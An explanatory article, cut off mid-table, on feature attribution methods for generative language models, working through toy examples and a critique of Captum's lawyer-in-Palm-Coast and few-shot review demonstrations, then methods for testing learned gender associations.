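# Using feature attribution to uncover learned associations in generative language models: worked examples and their limits

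## How the words of a prompt are given scores

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model in terms of its input. They divide the input into parts and give each part a score for how much it raised or lowered the output. The parts are pixels or patches for an image classifier, and words, phrases or whole examples in the prompt for a language model. Researchers developed most of these methods for classifiers. Two of them are based on mathematics from game theory and economics, where it was used to divide a joint payoff or a shared cost among several parties.

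People now apply these methods to models that write text. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) mentions someone who is debugging a summary and needs to know whether an invented claim came from the source document, and a safety researcher looking for the part of a prompt that triggered a harmful answer. People can also use the methods to look for associations. If a model completes a sentence about a lawyer in Florida with "playing golf", a researcher might ask whether "lawyer" or "Florida" contributed to that completion, and whether the model links lawyers with golf in other sentences.

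A question about how a word affected a model's output can involve three different claims: that the word changed this output, that the model has learned a general association, and that the model reasoned from the word to the output in a certain way. An attribution score is direct evidence about the first claim. Testing the second requires many more prompts, and testing the third requires another kind of evidence.

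### Probabilities and their logarithms

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A tokenizer may split even a common word like "spending" into "sp" and "ending". At each step the model computes one raw number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into positive probabilities that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. A sampling rule then picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes each step as a classification over the vocabulary, with an input that grows by one token every time. Methods built for classifiers can therefore be applied to text generation.

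The probability of a whole continuation follows from the chain rule of probability. Write *P* for the prompt and *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ for the tokens of the continuation. The model's probability for the continuation is the probability of the first token given the prompt, times the probability of the second given the prompt and the first, and so on to the end. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

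$$\log p(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid P)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid P, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

If a continuation has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is their product, 0.01. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities are about −0.69, −1.61 and −2.30, which add up to about −4.6, the logarithm of 0.01.

Adding the tokens' log probabilities is more practical than multiplying their probabilities, because the probability of any particular paragraph is so small that a computer may round it to zero, while its logarithm is an ordinary negative number. The sum also has a separate term for each token, so an analyst can calculate how much a word in the prompt contributed to "golf" and how much to "cooking", and add the two.

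The difference between two log probabilities is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities. A score of 0.69 therefore means that a word doubled the probability of the continuation, and −0.69 that it halved it, whatever the starting probability. But a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 gets the same score, 2.3, as a rise from 10 per cent to certainty, so a large score can belong to an output the model would hardly ever produce. Captum, Meta's open-source library for explaining models, uses the log probability by default and offers the plain probability as an option, according to its documentation, *LLM Attribution Classes*.

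Not everyone can obtain these numbers. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* that the log probabilities are easy to get when the analyst runs the model locally rather than through a chatbot or a vendor's interface.

### Target, feature and baseline

Before any method can produce a score, the analyst has to settle three things.

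The **target** is the quantity to explain, usually the log probability of a given continuation, which either the model or the analyst may have written. The analyst changes the prompt and measures how probable the same continuation becomes, without having the model generate a new one. Other targets include the entropy of the next-token distribution (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) and the difference between two candidate outputs, which is the basis of contrastive attribution.

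A **feature** is a part of the prompt that receives one score. A single token is often a poor choice of feature, though it is the obvious one. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, give the example of the Florida city Palm Coast. Replacing only "Palm" produces the name of a city that does not exist, and the model may react to it in unexpected ways. Captum lets the user treat "Palm Coast" as one feature, or tie a city to its state and a first name to its pronoun so that both change together. Grouping limits what the analyst can learn, because no method can separate the effects of a name and a pronoun that form a single feature.

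The **baseline** is what replaces a feature when it counts as absent, for example "Seattle" in place of "Palm Coast". Every attribution uses one, stated or not, because crediting a cause means comparing its presence with its absence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, base this argument on how people assign blame. For images, they could use a black picture to represent the absence of any object. Text has no equivalent, and Sarti, in the February 2026 lecture *Attribution, Tracing Influence to Inputs and Model Components*, says there is no good answer. Some older models learned to handle a special "mask" token during training, but models that only predict text from left to right did not. A common workaround is to replace a word with many random words and average the results, but this takes a lot of computation.

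Shilpika and colleagues average over the whole vocabulary. They put every possible token in the position being scored and weight each one by the probability the model itself assigns it there, given the rest of the prompt.

The choice of baseline determines what a score measures. Comparing "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" measures how the output changes when the prompt names a small city in Florida instead of a large one in Washington State. If the model links all of Florida with golf, comparing "Palm Coast" with another small Florida city might give a score near zero. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) suggest choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

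Nguyen argues that a set of scores for a text generator has no definite meaning until the analyst states the target, what stays fixed, and which features may receive credit. The last of these matters because the model predicts the next word from its own earlier words as well as the prompt. In this section, only words of the prompt receive scores.

### What a learned association is

A learned association is a tendency, acquired in training, for certain input content to make certain output content more or less likely across many prompts. For example, if "lawyer" raises the probability of "golf" across a wide range of sentences, the model has learned to associate the two.

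A learned association differs from a pattern in the training data, such as how often documents about lawyers mention golf. Training may leave a model with a weaker or stronger version of that pattern, or with none. A model can also associate two things that no document mentions together, because it treats similar words alike. To connect an output with the documents behind it, researchers use a separate group of methods called training data attribution.

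A learned association may also be false. A model trained on films, jokes and advertisements may have learned the stereotype that lawyers play more golf than doctors, but it would take a survey to find out whether they do.

Third, an association is different from a step of reasoning. A model could get from "lawyer" to "golf" through an intermediate idea such as "high income", or directly, because the two words appeared close together in its training text. The association is the same in both cases. Integrated gradients, one of the methods below, cannot distinguish the two routes if they lead to the same output for every possible input. Sundararajan and colleagues require this in their axiom of *implementation invariance*, which states that two networks that compute the same function must receive the same scores, however they are built inside. They also acknowledge in their conclusion that they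 have not addressed interactions between features or the logic the network uses.

### Four methods

Here *f* is the target. The actual input *a* has features *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, and the baseline input *b* has features *b*₁ to *b*ₙ. For any group *S* of features, *a*_S is the mixed input in which the features in *S* have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. *N* is the group of all *n* features.

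**Ablation** replaces one feature by its baseline and records the change in the target:

$$\text{Ablation}_i=f(a)-f(a_{N\setminus\{i\}})$$

Scoring *n* features by leaving out each one in turn takes *n* + 1 runs of the model. The method is easy to justify because anyone can repeat the experiment behind each score. Its weakness is that it changes one feature at a time. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) object in *Explainability for Large Language Models* that this treats the features as independent and ignores the correlations among them.

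**Shapley values** deal with this by trying each feature in every kind of company. Start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one after another, noting how much the target changes at each switch. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

$$\text{Shapley}_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(a_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(a_S)\bigr]$$

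The term in brackets is the amount feature *i* adds when the features in *S* are already in place. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before *i*. With five features there are 120 orders but only 32 different mixed inputs to run. With twenty features there are more than a million mixed inputs, so in practice analysts average over a sample of orders.

Shapley values are appealing because of a uniqueness result. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) prove that, among explanations that give each feature a number and add these up, only Shapley values meet three conditions together. First, the scores plus a fixed starting value must equal the output being explained. Second, a feature that counts as missing must score zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever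 the other features are, its score must not fall. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the theorem applies only after someone has decided what the output should be when features are missing, and that this decision can change the scores a great deal.

The **plain gradient** is the rate at which the target changes when a feature changes by a very small amount, measured at the actual input:

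$$\text{Gradient}_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}(a)$$

One backward pass through the network, an operation developers also use in training, computes the gradients for all features at once. This method therefore takes the least computation of the four, and it is the only one whose formula contains no baseline.

**Integrated gradients** bring the baseline back. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, adds up the gradients along the way and multiplies by the distance covered in each feature:

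$$\text{IG}_i=(a_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}\bigl(b+\alpha(a-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough in most of their experiments, but they used up to 1,000 for a translation system.

Two other methods are common in the literature. LIME runs the model on many altered versions of the prompt, fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results, and uses its coefficients as scores. Gradient methods compute a gradient for each number in a token's embedding, the long vector that represents the token at the network's input. They then combine these gradients into one score by adding them up or by taking the length of the gradient vector, though taking the length loses the sign.

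Ablation, Shapley values and LIME only require running the model on altered prompts. The plain gradient and integrated gradients require access to the model's weights, the numbers set by training, because they send a signal backward through the network. Outsiders therefore cannot use the gradient methods on a company's closed model. If the company also withholds the model's probabilities, outsiders cannot use the other methods in their usual form either, because those methods measure the probabilities.

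### Lawyer or Florida

The four methods can give different answers even when the analyst knows the model completely. Imagine one that predicts golf if the person is a lawyer or lives in Florida. Let *x* be 1 for a lawyer and 0 otherwise, let *y* be 1 for a resident of Florida and 0 otherwise, and let

$$f(x,y)=1-(1-x)(1-y)$$

The function is 0 when both inputs are 0, and 1 in the other three cases. The person in the prompt is a lawyer in Florida, so the actual input is (1,1). The baseline is (0,0), which represents someone who is not a lawyer and not in Florida.

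With ablation, removing "lawyer" changes the input to (0,1). The output is still 1, so the score for "lawyer" is 1 − 1 = 0. Removing "Florida" instead changes the input to (1,0). The output is again 1, so "Florida" also scores 0.

The gradient with respect to *x* is 1 − *y*, and the gradient with respect to *y* is 1 − *x*. Both are 0 at the actual input, where *x* and *y* are 1.

A Shapley value averages a word's contribution over the two orders in which "lawyer" and "Florida" can be added. In either order, the first word raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each word's Shapley value is 0.5.

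Integrated gradients follow the line from (0,0) to (1,1), where both inputs equal *α*. Along this line, the gradient with respect to *x* is 1 − *α*, which falls from 1 at the start, where neither condition holds, to 0 at the end. Its integral from 0 to 1 is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in *x*, which is 1, gives *x* a score of 0.5. The score for *y* is also 0.5.

Ablation and the gradient give zeros because both start from the actual input and change only one feature, while the other condition is still met and is enough on its own. Shapley values and integrated gradients also cover cases where the other condition is unmet or only partly met, and there each feature makes a difference. Shrikumar and colleagues described a similar case in 2017, using a small network whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 doesn't change the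 output, and both gradients are zero. They call this saturation and consider it a failure of both ablation and gradients.

It may be too harsh to call it a failure when ablation gives "lawyer" a score of zero. The score correctly shows that the model would still have predicted golf for a Floridian who was not a lawyer. It would be wrong, though, to conclude that occupation plays no part in the model.

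The two pairs of methods differ in **completeness**, the property that the scores add up to the target's value at the actual input minus its value at the baseline.

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{score}_i=f(a)-f(b)$$

In the toy case the right-hand side is 1 − 0 = 1. The Shapley values and the integrated gradients each add up to 1, while the other two sets of scores each add up to 0. Shapley values add up to the whole difference because, in any one order, the changes in *f* lead step by step from its value at the baseline to its value at the actual input, and averaging over orders keeps that total. Integrated gradients do so because the sum of the gradients, each multiplied by its feature's change from baseline to input, is the slope of *f* along the line between the two, and adding up that slope from one end to the other gives the total change in *f*.

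Completeness is also a check on the computation. Sundararajan and colleagues advise adding up the scores and using more steps if the sum is off. Using more steps can still be insufficient for some modern model designs. Nguyen tested a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and found that a large gap remained when the router made a new choice at every point along the line.

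A second toy function shows a drawback of the complete methods. Sarpong and Commey work through *f*(*x*,*y*) = *xy*, which here means that the model predicts golf only for someone who is *both* a lawyer and a Floridian. The table below shows the four methods' scores for the two functions at (1,1) with baseline (0,0). The ablation and gradient figures in the last column follow directly from the formulas.

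| Method | Needs the weights | Lawyer *or* Florida | Lawyer *and* Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | no | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Plain gradient | yes | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | no | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | yes | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Total change in *f* | | 1 | 1 |

The complete methods give the two rules identical scores, even though the rules are very different. Ablation gives them different scores, but these add up to too little for one rule and too much for the other. An analyst learns more by running both kinds of method. For example, two features that each have a Shapley value of 0.5 and an ablation score of 0 are substitutes for each other.

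Changing the baseline can change all of these scores, even when the model and the prompt stay the same. If we compare the Florida lawyer with a lawyer elsewhere, the baseline is (1,0). Under the "or" rule, every method that uses a baseline then gives both features 0, because the output is already 1 at the baseline. Under the "and" rule, "Florida" now gets the full 1 and "lawyer" gets 0, as Sarpong and Commey show for integrated gradients.

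Shapley values and integrated gradients can also give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0,0) and an input of (1,3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at 0 until both numbers have changed from their baseline values. The paper calls a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

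Text adds another source of disagreement. Shapley values use only whole replacements, here the four corners of the toy function. Integrated gradients also depend on the values in between, even though a word in a text cannot be partly replaced. Take *g*(*x*,*y*) = *x* + (1 − *x*)*y*³, which agrees with the "or" function at all four corners. The Shapley values are still 0.5 and 0.5, but integrated gradients now give 0.75 to "lawyer" and 0.25 to "Florida". In a language model, the points in between are blends of embeddings that match no word. The usual starting point, a vector of zeros, matches no word either. Sundararajan and colleagues admit this, but defend the choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

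### Faithful and plausible

Several sets of scores can be correct by their own formulas, so researchers need terms for judging them as explanations. The two standard terms come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model depends on. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful.

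Their own wording for faithfulness is stricter and refers to the model's true reasoning process. The weaker reading is more useful for attribution scores, because networks with quite different inner workings can receive the same scores. They warn that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case of all. The lawyer example carries this risk, because anyone who already thinks of lawyers as golfers will find a high score for "lawyer" convincing, whatever the model depends on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026) still uses both definitions and treats faithfulness as a matter of degree.

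### From one prompt to the model

All the scores so far belong to one prompt. Zhao and colleagues call this kind of explanation *local*, and an explanation of how a model works overall *global*. When a student asked Sarti during the lecture how many examples people normally use, he answered that gradient attribution applies to the example at hand, and that a single example does not reveal much. He said that learning about the model's general behaviour requires repeating the procedure on a dataset to see whether the trend holds.

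The toy function shows why, even though we know exactly how it works. With the same baseline, the Shapley value of "lawyer" is 0.5 for a lawyer in Florida and 1 for a lawyer in Ohio. The model's rule is the same in both cases, so neither value is the single strength of the link between lawyers and golf.

Supporting a claim that a model associates lawyers with golf requires testing many sentences, with different names, places and wordings, and recording how often the score for "lawyer" is positive and how large it is. The variety of the sentences matters as much as their number. If an analyst used ablation to test the "or" model on a thousand prompts, all about people in Florida, the score for "lawyer" would be 0 every time. The average would seem reliable, but a single prompt about a lawyer in Ohio would give a score of 1.

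## A worked example: a lawyer in Palm Coast and his hobbies

In December 2023, at a workshop on open-source language software in Singapore, Miglani and colleagues presented an example that uses Shapley values to look for learned associations. It was an early demonstration of new features in Captum and used an unnamed model from the time of Llama 2 and GPT-4. The paper includes the scores and the code, so readers can check what the scores measure.

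The prompt is "David lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include", and the continuation to explain is "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." Miglani and colleagues ask why the model predicted these interests. Perhaps it treats golf as a common hobby in Palm Coast or among lawyers. But their code supplies a fixed continuation, so the scores concern how probable that text is and do not show whether the model would have written it on its own.

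Five parts of the prompt are features: the name, the city, the state, the occupation and the pronoun. The remaining words, such as "lives in", stay in place throughout and receive no score. The researchers estimated the Shapley values from a random sample of orders and published these results, to which the last row adds the totals:

| Feature | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave (name) | 0.4660 | −0.2640 | −0.4515 |
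| Palm Coast (city) | 1.0810 | −0.8762 | −0.2699 |
| FL (state) | 0.6070 | −0.3620 | −0.3513 |
| lawyer (occupation) | 0.7584 | −0.1966 | 0.0331 |
| His (pronoun) | 0.2217 | −0.0650 | −0.2577 |
| *Sum* | *3.1341* | *−1.7638* | *−1.2973* |

Miglani and colleagues point out that the name "Dave" and the pronoun "His" both have positive scores for golfing and negative scores for cooking, which they present as a potentially biased association.

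### Turning the scores into factors

The paper describes the numbers as effects on the model's probability, but its methods section defines the target as a log probability. The table supports the log probability reading, because Palm Coast scores 1.081 for golfing and a probability can't change by more than 1.

The golfing column adds up to 3.13, and *e* to the power of 3.13 is about 23, so "golf" is about 23 times as likely after the real prompt as after a baseline prompt. Its baseline probability can't have been above about 4.4 per cent, because 23 times anything higher would exceed 100 per cent, and it may have been far lower.

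The city and state belong together, as do the name and pronoun. Adding their scores before converting them gives the following factors:

| Part of the prompt | Golf | Hiking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and state | 5.4 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Occupation | 2.1 | 0.82 | 1.03 |
| Name and pronoun | 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| All five features | 23 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

For golf, the place matters far more than the name and pronoun, and the occupation matters about as much as they do. For cooking, the name and pronoun roughly halve the probability, and so does the place, but being a lawyer makes almost no difference. The table shows the gender pattern that Miglani and colleagues single out, but their comment on it doesn't mention the largest effect.

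The three columns add up to 0.07, a factor of 1.08. Leaving aside "playing", "and" and the punctuation, which the table omits, the whole continuation is almost as likely at the baseline as after the real prompt, because the rise for golf cancels the falls for hiking and cooking. An analyst who scored only the complete continuation could have concluded that these details about Dave hardly mattered.

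The factors for the later words also depend on the earlier ones, because the model computes the probability of "cooking" with "golf, hiking" already in its input.

### The people in the baseline

Every factor in the table comes from comparing the lawyer with another person. The code in the paper's appendix builds that person from four lists. The name and pronoun are Sarah and "Her" or John and "His". The city is Seattle or Boston, the state is Washington or Massachusetts, and the occupation is doctor, engineer, teacher, technician or plumber. This gives 40 possible people.

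Half of the baseline people are men, which weakens the test for gender. When the baseline person is John, the baseline pronoun is also "His", so replacing the pronoun changes nothing. Replacing "Dave" with "John" keeps the gender the same, so any effect must come from something else the model links with the two names, such as age or social class. The score for the name mixes this effect with the effect of gender.

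We can estimate how much the male half of the baseline weakens the measured effect of gender. Suppose the model treats Dave and John alike, and the name and pronoun have separate effects that add together. About half the comparisons then show no effect, so the full change from Sarah to Dave is about twice the combined score. For golf that would be a factor of 4.0 instead of 2.0, and for cooking 0.24 instead of 0.49. Place would still matter more than gender for golf, but by a smaller margin, and gender would clearly matter more than place for cooking. The baseline doesn't weaken the measured effect of place in this way, because nobody in it lives in Florida.

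The choice of baseline cities also makes the factors hard to interpret. Seattle is close to mountains, and the model may well have learned to associate it with hiking. The factor of 0.29 could mean that the model associates hiking weakly with Florida or strongly with Seattle. Both baseline cities are also in the north, so the factor of 5.4 for golf might come from Florida's warm weather. A comparison with Arizona, which is also warm, would help test this.

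Likewise, the score for "lawyer" compares lawyers with a mixture of five occupations. If the model links golf with well-paid work, "lawyer" could score high against teachers and plumbers but close to zero against doctors. An earlier snippet in the same paper uses "doctor" as its only baseline, which might have given a quite different score.

It is unclear which city the table's numbers are for. The table and the main text refer to Palm Coast, but the appendix code has "Palm Beach", a much wealthier and better-known resort town whose link to golf could easily be different. The name also changes from David in the text of the example to Dave in the table and the code, which is probably a slip with little effect on the numbers. Because of these discrepancies and the unnamed model, nobody can reproduce the table exactly.

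### Mismatched prompts

The code pairs each baseline name with a pronoun but lists cities and states separately. Captum draws from each list independently, so half of the 40 possible people live in "Seattle, MA" or "Boston, WA".

More mismatches arise when the method switches features one at a time. If the city changes before the state, the prompt places the person in "Palm Beach, WA" or "Palm Beach, MA". If the state changes first, the result is "Seattle, FL" or "Boston, FL". Every comparison used to score the city or the state therefore includes at least one mismatched address. The name and pronoun also change separately, so "Dave" can be followed by "Her personal interests", and the model might take "her" to mean a different person.

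Miglani and colleagues knew of this danger and suggest grouping city with state and name with pronoun, but they don't do this in their own example. Adding the paired scores afterwards, as in the table of factors, only partly fixes the problem, because the mismatched addresses also appear in the comparisons used to compute the score for "lawyer".

Drawing the absent features at random causes this problem in general. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) contrasts random drawing with drawing the absent features to fit those that are present. With "Palm Beach" in the prompt, the second method would always fill in Florida as the absent state. But adding "FL" to the prompt would also restrict the absent city to cities in Florida, so "FL" can earn a score even if the model's output depends only on the city. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only when the features are independent,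 and a city and its state clearly are not. Grouping the city and state avoids having to choose between the methods for that pair.

### Which baseline the sum refers to

The factor of 23 may compare Dave with one randomly drawn person, not with the average of the 40 baseline people. Captum's current code runs the model once on a baseline prompt and then goes through 25 random orders by default, each starting from that one result and ending at the real prompt. By completeness, each column therefore sums to the log probability for Dave minus the log probability for the one person drawn. If the 2023 version worked the same way, golf was 23 times as likely for Dave as for one other person, perhaps Sarah, a teacher in Boston. The paper gives no details of the person drawn.

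The draw also affects the individual scores. Each feature comes first in about a fifth of the orders, so each score includes about a fifth of the gap between the drawn person and the average. Suppose the model gave golf a third of the probability for this person that it gave for a typical baseline person. The gap in log probability would be 1.1, and every score in the golfing column would be about 0.22 too high, which is as large as the score for "His". The ranking within the column would stay the same, because all five scores move together, but a small score might have the wrong sign.

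Each step also adds noise, because Captum's code for text templates draws a new baseline person every time it runs the model on an altered prompt. A step meant to isolate "lawyer" may therefore compare a lawyer in Boston with a teacher in Seattle. Averaging over 25 orders removes some of this noise, but a second run would still give somewhat different numbers. The table gives four decimal places, which is more precision than the method supports. Miglani and colleagues report no repeated runs or margins of error.

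The large effects remain despite these caveats. A combined score of 1.69 for city and state is hard to explain by noise alone, and its direction is unsurprising. Small entries, such as 0.0331 for "lawyer" and cooking, are less reliable, as is the exact division of credit between "Dave" and "His".

### The later tutorial

A later Captum tutorial repeats the example with a named model and corrects several of the flaws. It uses a chat version of Llama 2, stored at reduced precision to save memory. The text lists the model size as 7 billion parameters, but the code loads the 13-billion-parameter version.

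In the tutorial, the model completed the prompt about Dave with "travel, golf, and hiking". This model therefore produced golf by itself, and cooking was not among the first interests it listed. The tutorial then scores a different continuation, about playing the guitar and spending time with family. Captum explains the mostly positive scores by the model's confidence in this continuation, but the printed completion doesn't include it.

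The tutorial then improves the comparison in steps. Its first version with the five features deletes any feature that counts as absent, so removing the name leaves a sentence without a subject. The next version instead takes replacements for all five from one fixed person, Sarah, a doctor in Seattle. Compared with "Seattle", "Palm Coast" makes golf more likely and hiking less likely, which agrees with the directions in the 2023 table.

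The last version uses several baseline people and groups the features. City and state now form one feature, with "Seattle, WA" and "Boston, MA" as the only replacements. Name and pronoun form another, so no prompt can contain "Seattle, FL" or a Dave with "Her" interests. The program repeats the calculation three times and averages the results. The scores therefore no longer depend on a single baseline person, but three draws still cover few of the 40 possible combinations.

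Grouping also makes the calculation cheaper. Three features can enter in only six orders instead of 120, so the program can try them all.

Some problems remain. Two of the four baseline names are male, so the baseline still hides part of any gender effect. One of the two female pairs has "her" in lower case at the start of a sentence, and the replacement therefore changes capitalisation as well as gender. The occupations are the same mixture as before.

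The tutorial ends with integrated gradients, which score every token of the prompt and give "lives" the highest score. This doesn't contradict the Shapley values, which didn't include a score for "lives" because it was part of the fixed template. The baseline also differs. Captum's default baseline for token inputs is token 0, usually the "unknown" token, so integrated gradients probably compared the sentence about Dave with a row of unknown tokens. Against that baseline, a word that helps make the text a description of a person could matter more than any detail about him. The result may be correct, but it doesn't show whether the model links lawyers or men with golf.

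### Examples that lower the score for the right answer

The second application in the 2023 paper treats whole examples as features. The model has to classify the film review "I really liked the movie, it had a captivating plot!" as positive or negative. Before this review, the prompt can show up to four other reviews with their labels. This is called few-shot prompting, and developers normally expect the examples to help. The baseline is the same prompt without any examples.

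| Example | Its label | Shapley value for "Positive" | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The movie was ok, the actors weren't great | Negative | −0.0413 | 0.96 |
| I loved it, it was an amazing story! | Positive | −0.2751 | 0.76 |
| Total waste of time!! | Negative | −0.2085 | 0.81 |
| Won't recommend | Negative | −0.0399 | 0.96 |

All four scores are negative, which surprised Miglani and colleagues. The scores sum to −0.56. If they are again log probabilities, the four examples together multiply the probability of "Positive" by 0.57, so with the examples in the prompt this probability was at most 57 per cent, even if the model had been completely certain without them.

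Miglani and colleagues conclude that the examples reduced the model's confidence in "Positive". The tutorial repeats the experiment and states more broadly that the examples make a correct label less likely. Whether that is true depends on where the lost probability went, which neither account reports. Some of it may have gone to "Negative", which would make the model a worse classifier, but it may also have gone to another way of giving the right answer. Each example in the paper's code is a review in quotation marks, followed by an arrow and a label. A model that imitates this pattern might start by repeating the review, and so give less probability to "Positive" as its first word.

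Two invented cases show how different these outcomes are. Suppose that without examples the model gives "Positive" 95 per cent and "Negative" 4 per cent. With the examples, "Positive" falls to 54 per cent in both cases:

| | Positive | Negative | Other wording | log(Positive / Negative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 95% | 4% | 1% | 3.2 |
| Case A: the model becomes unsure | 54% | 45% | 1% | 0.2 |
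| Case B: the wording changes | 54% | 2% | 44% | 3.3 |

The four scores would add up to about −0.56 either way. But in case A the model gives the two labels nearly equal probability, and in case B it favors "Positive" slightly more strongly than before. Contrastive attribution between the labels would distinguish the cases, as would printing the probability of "Negative" with and without the examples.

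The example labelled "Positive" has the most negative score of all. If the examples had mainly pushed the model towards "Negative", this one should have pushed the other way. Its score fits a change of wording better, but this is weak evidence because it comes from one example on one review.

The call that computes the scores in the code contains no target text. In that case, the published version of Captum has the model answer the full prompt in up to 25 tokens, always choosing the most probable token, and uses that answer as the target. If the 2023 version did the same, the target was whatever the model wrote after seeing all four examples, which may have been the single word "Positive" or something longer.

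The other detail is a line that introduces the examples, which the code includes only when there is at least one example. Whichever example is added first also adds this line. Each of the four is added first in a quarter of the orders, so each receives a quarter of the line's effect. If the line alone lowered the log probability by 0.16, it would account for 0.04 of every example's score, which is the entire effect of the first and last examples.

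The examples also always appear in the same sequence. The "orders" in a Shapley value are the orders in which features are switched on, and they don't rearrange the text. These scores therefore can't separate the effect of an example's content from the effect of its position in the list.

### Testing the golf and gender claims

The scores for Dave suggest that the model links Florida, lawyers and men with golf, and women with cooking. To test whether these associations hold generally, a researcher could write a prompt for every combination of 40 names (20 male and 20 female), 20 cities (ten in Florida) and ten occupations. Each of the 8,000 prompts would have a real address and a pronoun that matches the name.

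With such a set, the researcher doesn't need Shapley values. They can record the log probability of "golf" after every prompt and compare averages, for example between all the men and all the women. Because the set contains every combination, they can also check whether the difference between men and women is larger among lawyers than among teachers, or larger in Florida than elsewhere.

The choice of names and places decides what the averages can show:

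- To separate gender from the particular name, the male and female names should be similar in age and social background. If the difference appears for Dave and Sarah but not for most other pairs, it isn't about gender.
- To find out whether "lawyer" stands for a high income, the occupations should include several well-paid ones.
- To separate Florida from warm weather and wealth, the places outside it should include warm cities and rich suburbs. The Florida cities should include some that aren't known for golf.

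The sentence needs to vary as well. "His personal interests include" is only one way to introduce hobbies, and a description of someone's weekend could give different results. Scoring hobbies without a strong link to either gender would also help. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) uses "watching movies" as a neutral item of this kind. If male names raised the probability of watching movies as much as that of golf, the score for "Dave" would be little evidence of a specific link between the name and golf.

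Neplenbroek and colleagues also combined users' stated identities with stereotyped interests. They built 14,000 conversations from templates in which a simulated user may state a gender, age group, race or social class, and then asks about neutral or stereotyped things. All three open models they tested made assumptions about the user's gender from stereotyped cues, even when these contradicted what the user had stated.

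Their experiment goes from interests to gender, whereas the Dave example goes from gender to interests. In a table of counts, an association between golf and men would be the same in both directions. A language model doesn't have to be consistent in this way, so each direction needs its own test. Two existing papers have simple prompt formats for going from interests to gender. The prompts in *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) mention one of ten sports, among other things, and ask for a suitable name. Each model produced 9,600 names for the English prompts. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) has templates like "My friend likes" followed by a hobby such as cooking.

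Text that models write more freely provides another kind of evidence. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had several models write short sentences in response to photo captions, and kept more than 130,000 training pairs for each model. They then ranked words by how much more often each appears with "man" or "woman" than expected by chance.

In the sentences from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, "golf" and "ironing" are both among the ten words most strongly tied to "man". "Golf" is missing from the lists for GPT-4 and Mistral 7B. GPT-4's list for "woman" includes "oven", "cookies" and "baking", while Llama's has "makeup" and "knitting" but nothing about cooking. These counts suggest that both parts of the gender pattern, golf for men and cooking for women, vary from one model to another, so a researcher would have to repeat the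 8,000 prompts for every model the claim is meant to cover. The counts can't show that the word "man" caused a model to write "golf".

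## Case studies over many texts: gender in translation, wrong answers and invented facts

Many questions about learned associations concern a choice between two outputs. Someone who suspects a gender bias wants to know why a model wrote "he" instead of "she", rather than why it wrote a pronoun at all. The film reviews in the last section raised a similar problem, because the scores covered only "Positive" and not "Negative".

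### Scoring the choice between two outputs

Contrastive attribution makes the choice itself the target. For an output *y* and an alternative *y*′, it scores each feature for its contribution to

$$\log p(y\mid P)-\log p(y'\mid P)$$

Yin and Neubig proposed this for language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022). Any of the four methods can compute the scores, because only the target changes.

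Under softmax, a token's log probability is its logit minus the logarithm of a sum over the whole vocabulary. That sum is the same for *y* and *y*′, so subtracting one log probability from the other cancels it, and the target is the difference between the two logits. A word that raises both logits by the same amount therefore gets a score of zero.

Suppose a model reads "The plumber was tired because" and gives these probabilities for the next word, before and after two replacements (the numbers are invented):

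| Prompt | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|
| The plumber was tired because | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| "because" replaced by "and" | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| "plumber" replaced by "person" | 0.20 | 0.15 |

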